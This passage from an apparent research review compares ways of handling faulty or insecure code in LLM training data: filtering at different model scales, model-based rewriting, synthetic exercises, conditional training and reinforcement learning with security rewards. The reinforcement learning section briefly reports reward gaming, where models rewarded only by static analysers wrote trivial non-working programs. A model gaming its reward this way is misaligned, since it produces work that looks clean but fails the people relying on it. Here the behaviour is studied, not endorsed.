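So far, the argument for keeping faulty code applies only to code paired with its fix. These pairs come from version histories, so developers can keep them and still filter ordinary files strictly. ByteDance, for instance, added commits to *Seed-Coder*'s training data only in the second phase of pretraining.

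### Larger models and later stages

On web text, the best filter becomes looser as models grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested how much of a corpus to keep at different levels of compute, increasing model size and the amount of data together. Keeping the top 3 per cent worked best with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and keeping the top 30 per cent worked best with 10²³. No model saw the same page twice, so repetition can't be the reason. The study suggests that larger models can learn from noisier, more varied text. When a model of fixed size was trained for longer, the best share to keep rose much more slowly.

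Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a large enough model needs any filter. They took 670 million tokens of raw web text, applied five filters of different strictness and trained models of several sizes for many passes over the data. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filters were better than no filter throughout training. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five filters, and it did so sooner for larger models.

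For a full web archive of 240 trillion tokens, they project that this would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the estimate they cite for today's largest pretraining runs. Until training runs reach that scale, they expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is limited.

Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk to the training data. Random strings did little harm to large models, and pages whose words were in random order even helped them. They expect false statements to do harm, because a model of any size will learn the wrong capital if Copenhagen often appears as the capital of France in its training data. Among the web pages they checked that related to exam questions, pages supporting the right answer were at least ten times as common as pages contradicting it.

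Bugs are more like the false statement than the random strings. When a description calls for a sorted list but the code after it returns an unsorted one, the model learns the wrong response to that description. If the result carries over to code, then as models get larger they will gain less from removing data files and generated code, which quality scorers catch fairly well. They would still benefit from removing plausible but faulty functions, which the scorers mostly miss.

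It isn't known whether this trend on web text carries over to code. The first of these two studies excluded code, and the second measured only how well models predicted text and answered general questions. None of the pass@1 ablations in earlier sections compares the same filter across several model sizes. Seo and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on GitHub files and found the opposite of the web-text trend, since it helped only the larger of their two models, but their benchmarks didn't involve writing programs. Improta and colleagues measured faults in generated code at only one model size.

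The stage of training matters because late stages use fewer tokens, so a strict filter causes little repetition there. The developer with the 100-billion-token pool could spend the first 180 billion tokens on two passes over the mildly filtered files, and the last 20 billion on one pass over the strict selection. The model would then train on the best files three times instead of ten. *Seed-Coder*'s developers similarly used a mild filter at first and especially good files later.

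Filtering still seems to help late in training, since Wei et al. and Improta et al. both found clear effects in models that were already pretrained. Neither team applied the same filter early in one run and late in another, so we can't tell from their experiments which stage benefits more.

It is also unclear how long the effect of an early filter lasts. Both studies on web text stopped at pretraining, before the training that turns a model into an assistant. For code, that later stage often includes training on problems with tests, which could correct some of the bad patterns a model learned from poor files but would be less likely to correct insecure patterns that pass the tests.

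## Is discarding poor code better than rewriting it, labelling it or correcting the model later?

A developer who finds the MD5 function in a corpus could delete it, have another language model rewrite it with a safer hash, keep it but label it insecure, or leave it alone and correct the trained model later. Rewriting has raised pass@1 much more than filtering has. But the main experiments on rewriting didn't count bugs or insecure patterns in generated code, and most attempts to reduce these directly come after pretraining.

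### Rewriting code in two stages

Fujii and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they had also tried as a grader, to rewrite the Python files that had passed their syntax check and linter. In the style stage, the model grades a file on the same ten questions as before, suggests improvements and writes a new version. It adds function descriptions, clearer names, error handling and type hints, which state what kind of value a function expects. The new version should still do the same thing as the original.

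Models trained on these files repeatedly imported libraries that don't exist or called undefined functions, chose slow algorithms, and wrote trivial snippets, such as code that only prints a constant. A second rewriting stage therefore makes each file self-contained, replaces inefficient algorithms and turns trivial code into more instructive examples. Fujii and colleagues also tried combining the two stages in one prompt with 19 instructions, but the model followed only some of them.

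They tested the rewritten files in the same way as their filters, by continuing the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Python files in training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered by syntax check and linter | 39.45 | 33.17 |
| Filtered, then rewritten for style | 48.60 | 41.10 |
| Filtered, then rewritten in both stages | 53.96 | 48.05 |
| Rewritten for style without filtering | 46.46 | 40.67 |
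| Half filtered only, half also rewritten for style | 41.16 | 35.73 |

The style stage added 9.2 points on HumanEval and 7.9 on HumanEval+, and the second stage added another 5.4 and 7.0. Each stage raised scores at all five checkpoints. Together they let the model solve about 24 more HumanEval problems, a gain of 2.7 standard errors by the pessimistic formula, while the syntax check and linter had added about four. With Qwen2-7B as the starting model instead, training on the rewritten files gave scores 10.3 points higher than training on Stack-Edu on both benchmarks.

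Filtering files before rewriting them made little difference. It added 2.1 points on HumanEval by the end of training, but the model trained on rewritten files that had not been filtered was ahead at three of the five checkpoints. Filtering still saves compute because it leaves about 40 per cent fewer files to rewrite. Training on an equal mix of rewritten files and filtered code that had not been rewritten produced only about a fifth of the style stage's gain on HumanEval, so a developer who keeps both kinds may lose much of the benefit.

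The style stage of the rewriting still discarded files that were too long for the model to process together with its instructions and answer. As earlier sections showed, removing long files can itself raise scores on short problems.

Fujii and colleagues estimate that the style stage took 23,703 GPU-hours, or 1.22 times as many as grading the files with the same model. This ratio understates the compute rewriting needs relative to filtering, because it leaves out the second stage, which would add roughly 13,000 GPU-hours at the same processing speeds, and because it assumes a 70-billion-parameter model grades every file, whereas most developers use a much smaller scorer. At these rates, producing a trillion tokens of rewritten code would take about 2.3 million GPU-hours. Perplexity filtering with the small neural model described earlier would take about 9,000 for the same amount of text.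 However, other developers can reuse the finished dataset without repeating the work.

### The rewriting model's skill and its faults

These large gains could come from leaked test questions. Fujii and colleagues searched all 16.1 billion tokens of the finished dataset for HumanEval and HumanEval+ prompts. They found no exact copies and no documents with a Jaccard similarity, a measure of shared content, of at least 0.8. This search would catch a copied problem but could miss a solution with a different description.

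The rewriting model might also have memorised HumanEval solutions and worked them into the files. Fujii and colleagues checked for this kind of leakage using a mathematics dataset that they had rewritten with the same model. Training on the rewritten version raised the score on GSM-Plus, a benchmark published after the model's knowledge cutoff, from 35.75 to 46.52. This is evidence against leakage in the mathematics data, but the check didn't cover the code. GSM-Plus also consists of altered versions of older problems, which the rewriting model could have seen.

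Even without leakage, the smaller model may be learning programming skill from the larger one. When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replaces a slow algorithm or supplies a missing function, it adds knowledge that the original file didn't contain. Fujii and colleagues attribute the gains to better data rather than to the transfer of instruction-following skills, because the files contain only code, without requests and answers, but that doesn't rule out the transfer of programming skill. They could have measured this by having the 8-billion-parameter model rewrite its own training files.

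Rewriting also makes files look more like HumanEval problems, because the style stage adds descriptions and the second stage makes each file self-contained. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on text in the test's format, as with the filters that select algorithms.

Models trained on rewritten code also pick up the rewriting model's style. After the style stage, scores on MBPP fell by about 10 points. Many MBPP problems require function names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, but the trained models changed these to the standard lower-case form, so the tests couldn't find the functions. Fujii and colleagues concluded that MBPP was unsuitable and stopped using it. They are right that the lower scores understate the models' ability to solve the problems, but the same renaming would also break a programmer's code if other files called the function by its required name.

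The model also introduced some errors. All the files had passed a syntax check before rewriting, but 0.73 per cent of a random sample of 100,000 had syntax errors after the style stage, and 0.46 per cent had them after the second stage. Fujii and colleagues didn't report how often rewriting changed what a program does. Such changes are a particular risk in the second stage, because a model replacing a missing function must guess what the function did.

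Neither prompt mentions security, so the style stage could give the MD5 function better names and a fuller description without changing the hash. The second prompt requires code that is "free of errors", so the model might repair the impossible condition in the temperature function, whereas a filter could only keep or discard the function. It is unknown whether the model would make such repairs reliably. If the rewriting model's code has a recurring flaw, rewriting could spread that flaw across millions of files.

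SwallowCode, the rewritten dataset, succeeded, but other kinds of rewriting may not help. DataRecipe, described by He and colleagues, improved every model tested by redesigning the training data in several ways at once. When its developers tested refactoring code and correcting mismatched descriptions separately, the results varied between models and showed no significant overall improvement.

### Turning selected files into exercises

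Tu and colleagues used existing code as inspiration for new exercises. For each file that their filter had labelled as an algorithm, they had DeepSeek-v4-flash write a self-contained task, an analysis, a solution and tests. They kept an exercise if all four parts were present, so one with a wrong solution would still be kept.

In the main experiments, the exercises used for training contained only tasks and solutions. Replacing half of the selected code with these exercises raised the average EvalPlus score from 31.42 to 39.84, a gain of 8.42 points, after training on 10 billion tokens in 11 programming languages. After 100 billion tokens, the gain was 10.11 points. Including the analyses and tests reduced the gain, perhaps because they left room for fewer exercises.

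The experiments on Python show how selection, rewriting and synthesis compare. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens, and every mixture was half natural code and half synthetic:

| Python code in training | EvalPlus average |
|---|---|
| Unselected files | 25.22 |
| Unselected files and exercises | 40.88 |
| Selected files | 43.13 |
| Selected files and textbook-style material | 43.90 |
| Selected files and rewritten code | 45.93 |
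| Selected files and exercises | 46.43 |

Selecting files raised the score slightly more than adding exercises to unselected files, and doing both worked best. The exercises are based on files that a filter has chosen, so they aren't an alternative to filtering. That filter mainly selects algorithms, so the comparison provides little evidence about removing poor code.

The scores in the last three rows are too close to show whether exercises are better than rewriting. The quality of the natural code mattered more. Four other synthetic datasets, including a newer version of SwallowCode, raised the average when Tu and colleagues mixed them with unselected files. But when they mixed the datasets with selected files, all four led to lower scores than the selected files alone.

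After its model-based filter produced only modest gains, *daVinci-LLM* suggested that filtering alone "may be insufficient" and that code might need rewriting. Its rewriting experiment was on mathematics, where the score on a set of difficult problems rose by 7 points. Synthetic questions and answers about code substantially improved the model's programming scores but did little for other subjects.

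All these results are pass@1 scores on short problems. A model that learns from correct, self-contained solutions may well make fewer of the mistakes that tests detect. But these exercises come from algorithm files, so a model is unlikely to learn much from them about writing secure database or web code.

### Keeping poor code but marking it

Conditional training keeps poor code in the corpus but labels it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored each line of a file and put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model then trains with the usual objective on the sequence

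c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ

where xᵢ is a line of code and cᵢ is its marker. The marker is "good" if the line's score is at least some threshold t, and "bad" otherwise. The model learns what kind of code tends to follow each marker. To get good code, a developer starts the model's output with the "good" marker.

Labelling lines this way is appealing for faulty code because the model can still learn about a library from a program with an insecure call, while the marker discourages it from imitating that line. It also avoids relying on a whole file's score, which one bug hardly affects. But the markers are only as accurate as the program that assigns them. If it misses a fault, the model learns to associate that fault with good code.

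In their code experiment, Korbak and colleagues measured style rather than bugs. They used pycodestyle, a static analyser, to count violations of PEP8, Python's official style guide. Each line's score was the negative of its violations per character, so a 40-character line with one violation scored −0.025. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of Python, then generated 4,096 short samples from each model.

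They also trained a model on filtered data, discarding files with a low average score and repeating the others to reach the same number of tokens. Filtering and conditional training both reduced style violations, but filtering reduced them more. Filtering also did at least as well as conditional training on HumanEval, and it was the only method that matched ordinary training on pass@100.

Filtering did worst on another measure of general ability, which was how closely each model's predictions matched those of a 12-billion-parameter Codex model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this measure favours models trained in the same way as the Codex model. HumanEval tests more directly whether a model can write working programs, so for code the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer labels to filtering. The paper's case for conditional training is based mainly on its other two tasks, avoiding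 offensive text and avoiding personal information.

The experiment is old and used a tiny model, so repeating it with a larger model and a security analyser would be more informative. SVEN, a related method, adds the signal after pretraining. According to He and colleagues, it uses about 1,600 carefully chosen examples to learn a prefix that steers an existing model towards secure code. Training on this small set made the generated code more secure and more often correct than training on an unchecked set about 19 times as large.

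### Correcting the model after pretraining

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, often with reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, a computer runs tests on them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. This directly rewards working code, but a program that uses the insecure hash function MD5 may earn as much reward as one that uses SHA-256, so developers who want secure code need an additional reward.

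Adding a static analyser to the reward can favour programs that do nothing, because they contain nothing to flag. In REAL, a method by He and colleagues that combines tests with analysers, rewarding only the analysers' results produced trivial programs that didn't work. Adding a reward for passing tests reduced the problem. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali, 2026) also combined the two kinds of reward. In a small pilot, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45 to 60 per cent. The analyser found no security problems in any of the programs, but the model passed at least one test on only 5 per cent of the tasks.

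Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, reward individual tokens instead of the whole program. This makes sense when a secure program differs from an insecure one only in the name of a hash function. They report that their training method, together with a dataset of repaired vulnerabilities, substantially reduced security problems in generated code.

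The broadest comparison, *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and then retested the main methods on one closed model and three open-weight models. In one method, a feedback loop, the model revises its code in response to an analyser's warnings and keeps a revision only if it passes the available tests. Compared with a single attempt, the loop reduced security problems per thousand lines by 61 to 65 per cent and maintainability problems by a similar share.

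That resembles the 63 per cent drop in flagged functions that Improta and colleagues achieved by cleaning their fine-tuning data, though the measures differ. Both results are weakened because the analysis that guides the improvement also helps to measure it. Kadam therefore used two benchmarks that check security by running tests or attacks on the generated programs. The loop was not significantly better on either benchmark than a simpler method with the same budget, in which a model wrote four programs and an analyser helped to pick one. A language model that judged code quality gave the loop lower marks than the simpler method for all four models.

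Picking the best of four programs raised the share that were both working and secure by about 7 percentage points for each of the open-weight models on BaxBench, a benchmark that tests complete web applications by attacking them. The closed model's gain of 2 points was within the margin of error. This method needs no new training, but it takes about four times as much computation per request.

The feedback loop may also affect correctness. HumanEval+ scores fell by 5 to 10 points for three models and rose by 3.6 for the weakest. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, neither the loop nor any other method made a significant difference. Kadam therefore suspects that the losses are specific to HumanEval+, where two of the models already scored about 96 per cent and may have seen the answers.

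Kadam applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to two of the open-weight models and saw the same pattern. Analysers found fewer problems in the resulting code than in code from the best-of-four method, but results on the two security benchmarks did not differ significantly. In a wider comparison of 66 published methods on one model, only one method clearly beat choosing from several attempts on the quality it was designed to improve, and one success among 66 could easily be chance.

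### Do differences in pretraining data survive later training?

Even the best current models write a lot of insecure code. On SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects, Kadam found that leading models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. Extensive training after pretraining has not solved the problem in these models. The result can't show how many of the remaining faults come from poor code in the pretraining corpus.

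Korbak and colleagues found some evidence that teaching preferences early works better. They switched models to conditional training after half or nine tenths of ordinary pretraining. Neither schedule worked as well as conditional training from the start. But the large differences were for offensive text and personal information, so this is only weak evidence about code.

Improta and colleagues' experiment is evidence for the opposite view, since cleaning a small fine-tuning dataset changed the model's behaviour considerably. The two results are compatible, because they didn't test whether cleaning the pretraining corpus would have worked even better. Their result suggests that developers who can clean only one dataset should consider cleaning the one they use last.

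*daVinci-LLM* cites research suggesting that later training amplifies the advantages of good pretraining instead of making up for poor pretraining. That claim concerns a model's abilities, and habits such as choosing MD5 may respond differently to later training. Fujii and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to isolate the effect of the pretraining data. Their large gains might shrink if every model were later trained on programming exercises, because part of what models learn from the rewritten files is how to write short, self-contained solutions.

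To settle the question, developers would have to give models pretrained on filtered, rewritten and unfiltered code the same later training, then count the faults in the code they generate. The answer may depend on the kind of fault. An analyser that can find MD5 in a corpus can also find it in a generated program, so a developer who always checks the output has less need to filter the corpus for it. But the analyser would miss a function that adds up the wrong column, whether in the corpus or in the output. Tests could catch that error after generation, but most files in a pretraining corpus don't come with tests that a filter could run.
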